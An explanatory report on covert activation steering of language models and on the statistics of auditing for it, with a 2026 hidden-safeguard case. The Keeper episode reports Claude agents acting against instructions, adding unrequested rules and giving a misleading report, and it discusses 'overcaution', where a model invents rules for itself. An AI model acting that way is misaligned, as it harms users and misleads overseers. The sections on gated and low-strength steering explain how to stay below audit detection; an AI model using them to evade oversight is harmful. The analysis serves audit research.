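# Conditional and low-strength steering of language models, and whether behavioural audits can detect it

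## What is covert steering, and what does an audit look for?

Activation steering changes a language model's answers by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, partway through the calculation, without changing the stored weights or the user's question. Researchers mostly use the technique openly, to study models or to make them more truthful or less biased. Steering is covert when an operator uses it on the public without saying so. In this report, an audit is an attempt to detect covert steering by testing the model's behaviour or, if the operator cooperates, by looking inside the model.

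### How a push changes the next word

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that update it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Steering works because a vector added by hand becomes part of the same sum, and the later layers process it along with the rest.

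After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). The logarithms of those probabilities are called logprobs.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write the whole intervention in one line:

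h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a question "yes" or "no", so the two logits are equal. If steering at this layer raises the final logit of "yes" by 0.4 relative to "no", the odds of "yes" go from 1:1 to about 1.5:1, and its probability rises from 50% to about 60%. No single reply looks odd, because the unsteered model could have given the same one.

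Lee and colleagues note that a strong push can make the text incoherent, while a weak one may do nothing. How strong a push a given α produces depends on the size of the residual stream, which varies between layers and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also reports the push relative to the typical size of the stream at that layer, and "low strength" only makes sense as a relative measure.

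### Where the vector comes from

The most common way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of means. This involves running two sets of prompts that differ in only one respect through the model, recording the residual stream at one layer, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. For example, suppose the residual stream had only three numbers. If prompts that end in a refusal average (2, 1, 0) and prompts that end in compliance average (0, 1, 0), the steering vector is (2, 0, 0). Adding this vector at strength 0.5 to a stream of (1, 3, −1) gives (2, 3, −1), which has moved toward refusing and is otherwise unchanged. A negative strength steers away from the behaviour (*Sweep Less, Steer More*, 2026).

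Methods used in practice differ mainly in how many examples they use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition as subtracting a single pair of prompts and Contrastive Activation Addition as averaging over many pairs. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for single concepts such as London by recording the stream on a prompt of the form "Tell me about London" and subtracting the average over 152 neutral words. For refusal, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an acceptance ("Sorry I can't" against "Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Instead of plain subtraction, they then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to extract the main direction of variation.

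*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the vector then encodes those differences too. This may help an auditor, because the extra differences can produce off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the operator did not intend. These may be easier to spot than the intended shift.

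Clamping is a different operation, which fixes the activity of a "feature" at a chosen value whatever the prompt and leaves the rest of the residual stream as it was. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Many of the features matched a recognisable concept. When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

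Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on one prompt and 0 on another. Adding 2 gives 5 and 2. Clamping to 2 gives 2 on both, which weakens the concept where it was strong and strengthens it where it was absent. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition to avoid this reversal. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), which studies a speech model, instead favours clamping, because addition applies the same push whatever the stream's current state, and the pushes compound as the model continues from its own steered output. The choice may not matter much for text, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compared the two methods on language models and found no essential difference.

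The source of the steering direction may matter more. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where clamping a feature had worked and tried vectors made from a handful of examples instead. The vectors worked in two cases. They add that vectors made from more examples might work as well as features or better.

### Three designs for staying unnoticed

An operator who wants to shift a model's answers without anyone noticing has to limit the steering in some way, and the simplest is to limit its strength. Always-on, low-strength steering applies to every input, and the operator relies on the shift being hard to distinguish from the ordinary randomness of the model's replies.

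Gated steering is applied only when a detector finds that the input falls under a trigger topic, so it can be strong. Lee and colleagues built such a system for benign purposes, with rules such as refusing whenever the input concerns hate speech. The one disclosed commercial case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also involves steering on chosen topics.

The operator can also limit the subject of the shift by applying the vector widely but choosing one that changes answers on a single narrow matter, such as one company or political dispute. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a related method, which adjusts whether a model refuses questions on sensitive topics.

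These designs pose different problems for an auditor. A small always-on push affects every reply, so the auditor can use almost any prompt but needs a great many replies. A gated push may be obvious on a prompt that opens the gate, but on every other prompt the output probabilities are exactly those of the unsteered model, so testing more of those prompts will not reveal it. A vector used for a narrow shift may still be active on unrelated questions, where it can have small off-target effects. An operator can also combine these designs.

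### Who can steer, and how it differs from a hidden prompt or retraining

Steering requires control of the software that serves the model, so someone who only sends questions over the internet cannot do it. The operator with that control may be the company that trained the model, a hosting firm running somebody else's openly released weights, or an employee with the right permissions. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The plug-in lets the operator list the vector, the strength and the layers in a file, and override them for each request. The paper reports only a small slowdown, so slow replies would be a poor clue that a model is being steered.

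Employees are a plausible source of covert steering. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the user's words) reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Two were officially blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

Those incidents involved hidden text, which is the older way of changing answers quietly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they modify. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, and steering changes the activations, the numbers that pass through the model during a run. A model may repeat a hidden prompt, or an investigator may reconstruct it from the model's outputs. Fine-tuning produces a different weight file, which anyone with the original can compare. A steering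 vector leaves the weight file unchanged and adds no text to repeat or reconstruct, and the operator can switch it off in the middle of an investigation.

### An audit as a statistical test

To check a suspect model against a clean one, an auditor has to compare the distributions of their replies to the same question, which makes the audit a hypothesis test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that comparing single replies fails because a model that draws its tokens at random can give two different replies even when nothing has changed.

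The test starts from the null hypothesis that the service behaves exactly like the reference copy. The auditor collects replies from both, measures the gap between them, and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Chauvin and colleagues calculate it by pooling the samples from both sides, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a random split shows a gap at least as large as the real one. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

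The test can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm if it rejects when nothing has changed, and the threshold caps how often this happens. A missed detection occurs when it fails to reject despite a real change, and the rate depends on the size of the change and the number of samples. If the model now answers "yes" 60% of the time instead of 50%, a standard test with 100 answers from each side and a 5% threshold misses the shift about seven times in ten. With 1,000 answers from each side, it misses about once in 200. A small audit that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

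An audit's ability to detect steering depends on what it compares the service with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the auditor has a fully accessible copy of the model the operator claims to serve, which is realistic for models with openly released weights but rarely for commercial ones. Chauvin and colleagues need no copy of the model because they compare a service's output with its own earlier output. But if the operator was already steering before the first measurement, the earlier output was steered too, and the comparison shows no change.

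To express how far apart two distributions lie, researchers commonly use the KL divergence. In words: go through the outcomes, take the logarithm of how much more probable the reference copy makes each one than the suspect model does, and average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under the reference copy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a reference copy at 50/50 and a steered model at 60/40 the sum is

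0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020 nats

Identical distributions give zero. A steered model at 99/1 gives about 1.61 nats, but swapping the two models gives about 0.64, so the order matters.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, apply the same formula to each token of a reply and average over a batch of ordinary conversations. This average depends heavily on which conversations are included. For example, a gated push of 1.61 nats that activates on one prompt in a thousand averages about 0.0016 nats. That is less than a tenth of the figure for the mild 60/40 shift on every prompt, even though the gated push almost completely determines the answer on its trigger topic.

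### What the auditor knows and what the auditor can see

In an untargeted audit, the auditor chooses prompts without knowing what the hidden change concerns. In a targeted audit, the auditor tests for a named topic, behaviour or beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger, who trained models to be loyal to one politician, divide the auditor's knowledge into five levels. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that these can include secret loyalties. At the third and fourth, the auditor also knows either the condition that activates the loyalty or the name of the beneficiary. At the fifth, the auditor knows both and only has to verify the loyalty. Most public scrutiny of commercial models presumably starts near the first level.

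Auditors differ in their access to the model as well as in what they know. An auditor with text-only access must estimate every probability by counting how often each outcome appears in the replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which evaluators can query a model but not inspect its internals, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. An auditor with logprobs can read the probabilities of the most likely tokens directly, so a move from 50% to 60% can show up in a few requests instead of hundreds. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, return logprobs. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because they depend on the hardware and on which other requests are processed in the same batch. An auditor with access to activations can inspect the residual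 stream, where the operator adds the steering vector.

How much access helps an auditor depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks as stand-in auditors and varied their access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for telling whether a developer had reported a model's real response or substituted its response to a different input. This second task is more similar to covert steering because both involve an operator who misrepresents the model, though the audited models were small classifiers, not language models.

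Real investigations can be far more limited than this. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

All such tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as users. An operator who can set the steering strength for each request can also set it to zero for a suspected auditor, which is why *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

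### Changed, changed how, and by what means

Discussions of detection often conflate whether something has changed, what has changed, and whether steering caused the change. A method can work well for one of these questions and be useless for another.

Most statistical audits test only whether something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues say they do not try to distinguish between sources of change. When an audit rejects the null hypothesis, the cause may be a hidden prompt, fine-tuning, a different model, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), or even new graphics cards.

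Identifying what has changed is harder than detecting that something has. The auditor must find the topic and the direction of the shift, and a measurement far from that topic, such as the logprobs of one arbitrary token, will not reveal either. The same gap can appear when models report on their own internal states. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to report when someone had injected a concept vector into them. Their best model detected 95.5% of injections but named the right concept in only 71.2%.

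It is even harder for an outside auditor to show that steering caused the change. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) cites work showing that the effects of prompting, steering and light fine-tuning can take the same mathematical form, a small structured update to the weights. If the three methods can have equivalent effects, an auditor cannot tell from replies alone which one the operator used. To find out, the auditor has to examine activations, or the serving software and its configuration files.

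## Has a deployed model been steered on chosen topics without users being told?

Anthropic disclosed one such case in June 2026. For about two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, the company covertly weakened the model's answers to some requests about building frontier language models. It listed steering vectors as one of three methods but did not say which it used where, so it is still unclear whether a steering vector was ever applied to a real user's request.

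### What Anthropic announced

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. The launch post described three of these, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). In each case, a classifier (a separate system that labels requests) passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

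A fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the software that trains a large model across many machines, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request over to another model. Instead, they would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Together, these methods cover all three places where an operator can intervene.

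Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is roughly one request in 3,300, so an auditor who sampled ordinary traffic at random would rarely see an affected request. The share could have been much higher within the affected organisations. If one organisation in a thousand accounted for all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. AI developers presumably send more traffic than average, which would lower that figure, but probably not to anything near 0.03%.

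### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting the answers and for hiding the limit. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop the people most willing to break them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later clarified that its main target was foreign adversaries.

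Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement on the reversal, quoted in a second post by Willison (2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, since those who see a notice know the classifier has fired and can reword the request until it stops firing. A classifier robust enough to withstand this takes time to get right, and in practice it also catches many harmless requests. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which allowed it to ship the model quickly with very few false positives.

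The argument that hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat has some force. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that many automated attacks on safeguards try large numbers of prompts and build on the ones that get through. These attacks need a clear signal of success, and a slightly worse answer is a poor signal. The post also asks why, in that case, Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to audit, because an honest auditor would use the same signal that helps an evader find the edge of a classifier.

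### The objections

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

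Other objections concerned concealment and would apply to any covertly steered model. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also feared the policy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model.

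*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a hidden safeguard may stay inaccurate because users cannot report mistakes they never see. When a visible safeguard blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the company can correct the classifier. A hidden safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. The author asked friends in AI safety research whether their own work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they were reluctant to use Fable as a result.

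Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may keep rivals from using its model, but he still thinks the hidden version was a serious mistake. He argues that the share of altered requests is the wrong measure of harm. If 0.03% of requests are altered but users worry about 3% of all requests, and suspect sabotage whenever machine-learning output looks odd, the hidden version does more damage than a visible safeguard that fires ten times as often. This seems right, and the accusations that followed in November are what we would expect if it is.

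### The reversal and what replaced the safeguard

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It promised the change "starting this week", so it is unclear exactly when the hidden version stopped. An Anthropic employee later said the hidden version had lasted two days.

Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026). A changelog entry dated 11 June records that an earlier version described different safeguards. Section 1.5 now describes a classifier that works like the others. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have opted into automatic fallback.

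The visible version produces more false alarms for users, as Anthropic acknowledged to Goldman. One commenter on the LessWrong post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told. This is a single anecdote about a change of model, not steering. But if a user cannot spot a swap to a weaker model, modest steering of the original model would presumably be even harder to spot.

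The revised Section 1.5 no longer mentions steering vectors, but Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, still contains some technical information. There Anthropic describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. The developers then tracked distress using outward signs and probes of the model's internal state. By these measures, the model showed no more distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

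This is useful to an auditor because cruder forms of the intervention left signs in the model's reasoning, at least one of which was gone in the launched version. But Anthropic was measuring distress, not detectability, so the result does not establish that the reasoning looked normal in other ways.

### No outside test measured the effect

Anthropic published an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, but did not say which method it applied to which requests, how strong any steering was, or how much worse the answers became. It also gave no number for its claim of "very few false positives". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an affected user got a somewhat less helpful answer or one with serious faults.

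No outside group appears to have measured what Fable's customers received. METR, an independent evaluator, tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some involving research and development, but it was estimating what the underlying model could do. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged on X that the new model would "secretly degrade its IQ". SemiAnalysis offered no measurement with the claim. An outside group would have had about two days to run a comparison and would have lacked a reference copy, since only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

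A safeguard's effect on performance is easier to identify when the safeguard is visible, as Anthropic's own benchmark results show. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which could explain the gap. If the safeguard had been silent, an outside tester would have seen only a lower score. That score might also have changed later, because Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, as The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out.

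The public learned of the hidden safeguard from a passage Anthropic wrote. No audit found it, and if Anthropic had left out the passage, it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could have established within two days that the safeguard existed.

### The accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, developers began posting that Claude was quietly sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) collects the main cases. An artist who posts as Astropulse had used Claude to help build a model that generates pixel art. The model still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while a version built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that this was not a side-by-side test, because the Neon session had started from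 Claude's work. The comparison also included only one run of each.

The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He asked Neon to check Keeper's code for sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Neon found that Claude had added a rule discarding members' stated preferences about skin tone. According to Keeper, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The logs he published show Claude's agents acting against instructions and giving a misleading report. But they also show Claude telling an engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and a one-line note in the summary sent with the code for review.

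Arbus denied the accusation on 28 November. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote on X. *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he offered another explanation, "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Arbus said that Anthropic had seen this in several models and in its internal work. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, he also denied that the company degrades answers about AI research while the model runs, apart from those first two days in June.

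Arbus confirmed that Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2, the current model, to stay close to the less capable Opus 5.5 at language-model research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz had already noticed that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released. He thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to stay below one of its own risk thresholds, but Arbus's statement does not confirm that motive. If a user found Fable 5.2 disappointing at machine learning, the cause could therefore be this training rather than interference with their session.

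### Why transcripts do not settle it

A poor answer to a machine-learning question could come from hidden steering, a limit built in during training, overcaution or an ordinary mistake. All four can produce the same transcript. To prove steering, the user would need to compare the answer with what the same model would have said without it, and only Anthropic can run that comparison.

The accusers tried to get around this by asking a model. Kozloski told Neon to look for sabotage. Another developer asked it to find where Claude had added "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Prompts like these encourage a model to report what it was told to look for. It would have been fairer to give Neon the same instructions with a mixture of code by Claude, other models and people, without saying which was which.

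Questioning Claude itself gives no better evidence. One user got it to write that the Keeper episode "was sabotage of that user, full stop", but it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Soha quotes the software founder Drew Breunig as saying that such confessions prove nothing, because chatbots almost always apologise when challenged, even when they were right.

Anthropic could not clear itself by publishing thousands of good answers either, because they would still be consistent with a gate that opens on one request in 3,300. It asked the accusers for their session identifiers, which Infobae reports would let it check whether any of the withdrawn restrictions had played a part. That may well resolve individual cases, but only for people who trust Anthropic to read its own records honestly. Guillaume Verdon, a technology founder who posts as Beff Jezos, asked for third-party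 audits instead because, he said, the company had "done this in the past".

On the published evidence, overcaution explains the Keeper case better than covert steering does. The rule concerned dating preferences, not frontier model development, and it was in the code, where a reviewer could have read it. The machine-learning complaints are harder to judge because nobody has published a controlled comparison.

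### Why users caught the changes to Grok

In the three Grok incidents of 2025 that Chauvin and colleagues describe, users noticed the changes just by reading the replies and needed no reference copy of the model or statistical test. In May, the chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. In July, it produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler.

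In the narrower February incident, someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The effect would not have stood out in most conversations, but users found the instruction because it was written in the system prompt and Grok repeated it when they asked. Asking the model could have exposed only one of Anthropic's three methods, prompt modification, and a weaker answer to a hard engineering question would not have looked strange.

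## How much can a small push change before it shows?

A push that raises an answer's probability from 50% to 55% produces no bizarre replies like Grok's, so an outside auditor can detect it only by counting answers. The number of answers needed depends on the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the push. For small pushes, a short formula gives this divergence.

### The cost of a small push

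Suppose the operator adds a small vector u to the residual stream just before the output layer. That layer multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix W to get the logits, so the push changes them by Wu, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions is then

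KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to a push in each direction. uᵀFu is the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its unsteered probability.

The formula has no term proportional to u because the divergence is zero with no push and can never be negative. Zero push is therefore a minimum, where the slope is zero and only the curvature is left. The formula uses the variance because softmax depends only on differences between logits. For example, a push that raises every logit by 5 has zero variance and changes no probabilities.

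If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", a push that raises the "yes" logit by 0.1 and lowers the "no" logit by 0.1 raises the probability of "yes" to 55%. The push has a variance of 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.005 nats. Doubling the push gives the 60/40 example from earlier, which doubles the effect from 5 points to 10 but quadruples the divergence to 0.020 nats.

For small pushes in general, the change in an answer's probability grows in proportion to the push's strength, while the divergence between the steered and unsteered models grows with the square of that strength. The order in which the two models are compared matters when the divergence is large, but it makes almost no difference here.

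Operators usually steer at a middle layer, and the later layers transform the push before it reaches the logits. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) accounts for this by replacing W with the rate at which the logits respond to a change at that layer, plus a correction for curvature. The leading term is still quadratic in the steering strength.

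### Why direction matters more than length

Steering vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the logits, so a vector's length is a poor guide to the divergence it causes. Entesari and colleagues measured length and divergence on 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, using vectors optimised to raise the score that a second network gave to each reply. With no limit on the push, the vectors reached a combined length of 475 and a divergence of 162 nats per reply. A rival method used vectors more than five times as long, but its divergence was less than twice as large. When they penalised uᵀFu, the length fell by 28% and the divergence by 71%.

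These pushes are far too large for the small-push formula to be exact, but they show that an auditor who finds a low strength in a configuration file should not assume the effect is small.

In the same experiment, steering with the penalty on uᵀFu scored highest, but it diverged from the unsteered model by 47.5 nats per reply. An auditor who could compute both models' probabilities for a text could usually detect a divergence that large from one reply. Penalising only the length of u brought the divergence below 1 nat, but the best steered replies then scored lower than the best of 256 unsteered ones.

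### How many answers an auditor needs

Most outside auditors cannot compute those probabilities and have to estimate them by counting answers. Suppose an auditor knows that the unsteered model answers "yes" with probability p, and asks the suspect model the same question n times. Even if the suspect model is unsteered, its share of "yes" answers will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n).

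To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor raises the alarm only if the share is at least 1.645 standard deviations above p. To catch a real shift 80% of the time (80% power), the shifted average must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. For a shift of size Δ, this gives

n ≈ 6.2 × p(1−p) / Δ²

Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. For a small shift, the KL divergence is about Δ²/(2p(1−p)), so the rule becomes n ≈ 3.1/KL. The table applies this rule to a question where the unsteered model gives the measured answer 50% of the time.

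| Steered probability | Divergence (nats) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | about 150 |
| 55% | 0.005 | about 620 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | about 15,500 |
| 50.5% | 0.00005 | about 62,000 |

These figures are favourable to the auditor because they are based on knowing the baseline exactly and testing for a shift in one direction. An auditor who does not know the direction needs about 790 answers, rather than 620, to detect the move to 55%. An auditor who instead has to estimate the baseline by sampling a reference copy needs about 1,240 answers from each model. All these figures apply only if the auditor is asking a question that the steering affects.

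How easily an auditor can detect a push also depends on the question. The push that raises an answer's probability from 50% to 55% would raise a probability of 1% to only about 1.2%, and detecting that change would take more than 13,000 answers. An auditor does better with questions on which the model is nearly undecided, which are also the ones where a given push has the most effect for the operator.

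The harm from a small push grows with the number of people who use the service, but the number of answers an auditor needs to detect it stays the same. Suppose an operator raises the share of responses that give a particular answer from 50% to 50.5%. In an audit of 10,000 responses, the measured share has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, as large as the shift itself, so the audit misses the shift about three times in four. If the service gives a billion such responses, the push changes about 5 million of them.

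### The limit set by Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event to √(KL/2), so an operator who wants a large effect on a question cannot also keep the KL divergence on that question negligible.

To prove the inequality for a yes/no question, let p be the unsteered probability of "yes" and q the steered one. As q moves away from p, the divergence changes at the rate (q−p)/(q(1−q)). Since q(1−q) is never more than ¼, this rate is at least 4(q−p) in size, which is the rate at which 2(q−p)² changes. The divergence and 2(q−p)² are both zero when q equals p, so the divergence is always at least 2(q−p)². Rearranging gives the inequality. It extends to replies of any kind because sorting them into those with some feature and those without cannot increase the divergence.

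A divergence of 0.005 nats limits the change in an answer's probability to 5 percentage points, which the move from 50% to 55% almost exactly reaches. Moving an answer by 20 points requires a divergence of at least 0.08 nats on that question, and an auditor who asked it would need about 40 answers to detect the change. An operator who wants a large effect to go unnoticed must therefore rely on the auditor either never asking the question or measuring the wrong part of the reply.

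### Small changes per token add up

The second hope is more realistic than it may seem, because a push can be nearly invisible at any single token and still change the whole reply a great deal. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text the steered model might have written so far.

In a benign use of steering, Azizi and colleagues made models reason more briefly on mathematics problems. They set the strength to keep the next-token divergence within 0.001 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small can change the probability of any single next token by at most 2.2 percentage points. Yet the written reasoning became up to 67% shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

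The two results are compatible. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.6 nats over 600 tokens, which can change the probability of some feature of the reply, such as exceeding a certain length, by up to 55 percentage points. The team calculated the steering strength from 50 sample states and did not enforce the limit at every token, so the real divergence may have been higher at some tokens.

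An auditor who examines only the first token of each reply could therefore find nothing while users receive plainly different answers. By the rule above, 0.6 nats would be detectable from about five full replies, but only by someone who could calculate each reply's probability under both models. Anyone else would have to guess which feature of the text to count.

### What happens as operators raise the strength

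In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the quadratic rule differently. They studied how much steering worsens the predictions of a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, measured by cross-entropy (the average surprise at the actual next token). The increase has no linear term, and its leading term is half the variance of the logit changes times the strength squared. In such a model, the increase in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, so this result is the same as the Fisher formula.

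The team then tested eleven real language models on a million tokens of web text. In all of them, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and levelled off at high strengths, where the output no longer depends on the prompt. The quadratic rule therefore seems safe to use for real models when the push is small.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the intended effect of steering mostly follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. For concepts such as joy and depression, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. If a concept is almost absent without steering, a weak push acts on the flat lower part of the curve. They point out that word probabilities can change there while the relevant words remain too rare to turn up in samples.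 An auditor with logprobs could see a change that a reader of replies would miss, although users would hardly be affected either.

Weak steering may have no more of the intended effect than a push in a random direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, with random vectors. On a Gemma model, the average effect of the real vectors was clearly separate from that of the random ones by about half the strength at which it peaked. The effect rose more steeply with strength on a Qwen model, so the strength needed to produce a distinguishable effect varies between models.

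Other behaviours change at lower strengths. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) used steering to put simulated survey respondents into a mood. At the lowest strength tested, steering towards a feeling of lacking control had a larger effect than the written prompt it was meant to replace, while steering towards gratitude had a smaller effect than the prompt. The effect grew with every increase in strength, but at the highest strength only 72% to 77% of replies were in a usable format.

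*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) instead found that, across many personas, the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The patterns probably differ because the studies covered different ranges of strength. All the studies suggest that steering too hard damages the text, which makes heavy steering easy to notice even without a reference copy.

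The same steering strength can also have different effects in chat and in agents. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested vectors on six models, both in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools over several steps. In the agent, Gemma-3-12B reached half of the full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat, whereas Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more strength than in chat. On Llama, the effect in the agent ranged from 7% of the chat effect at one strength to 111% at another.

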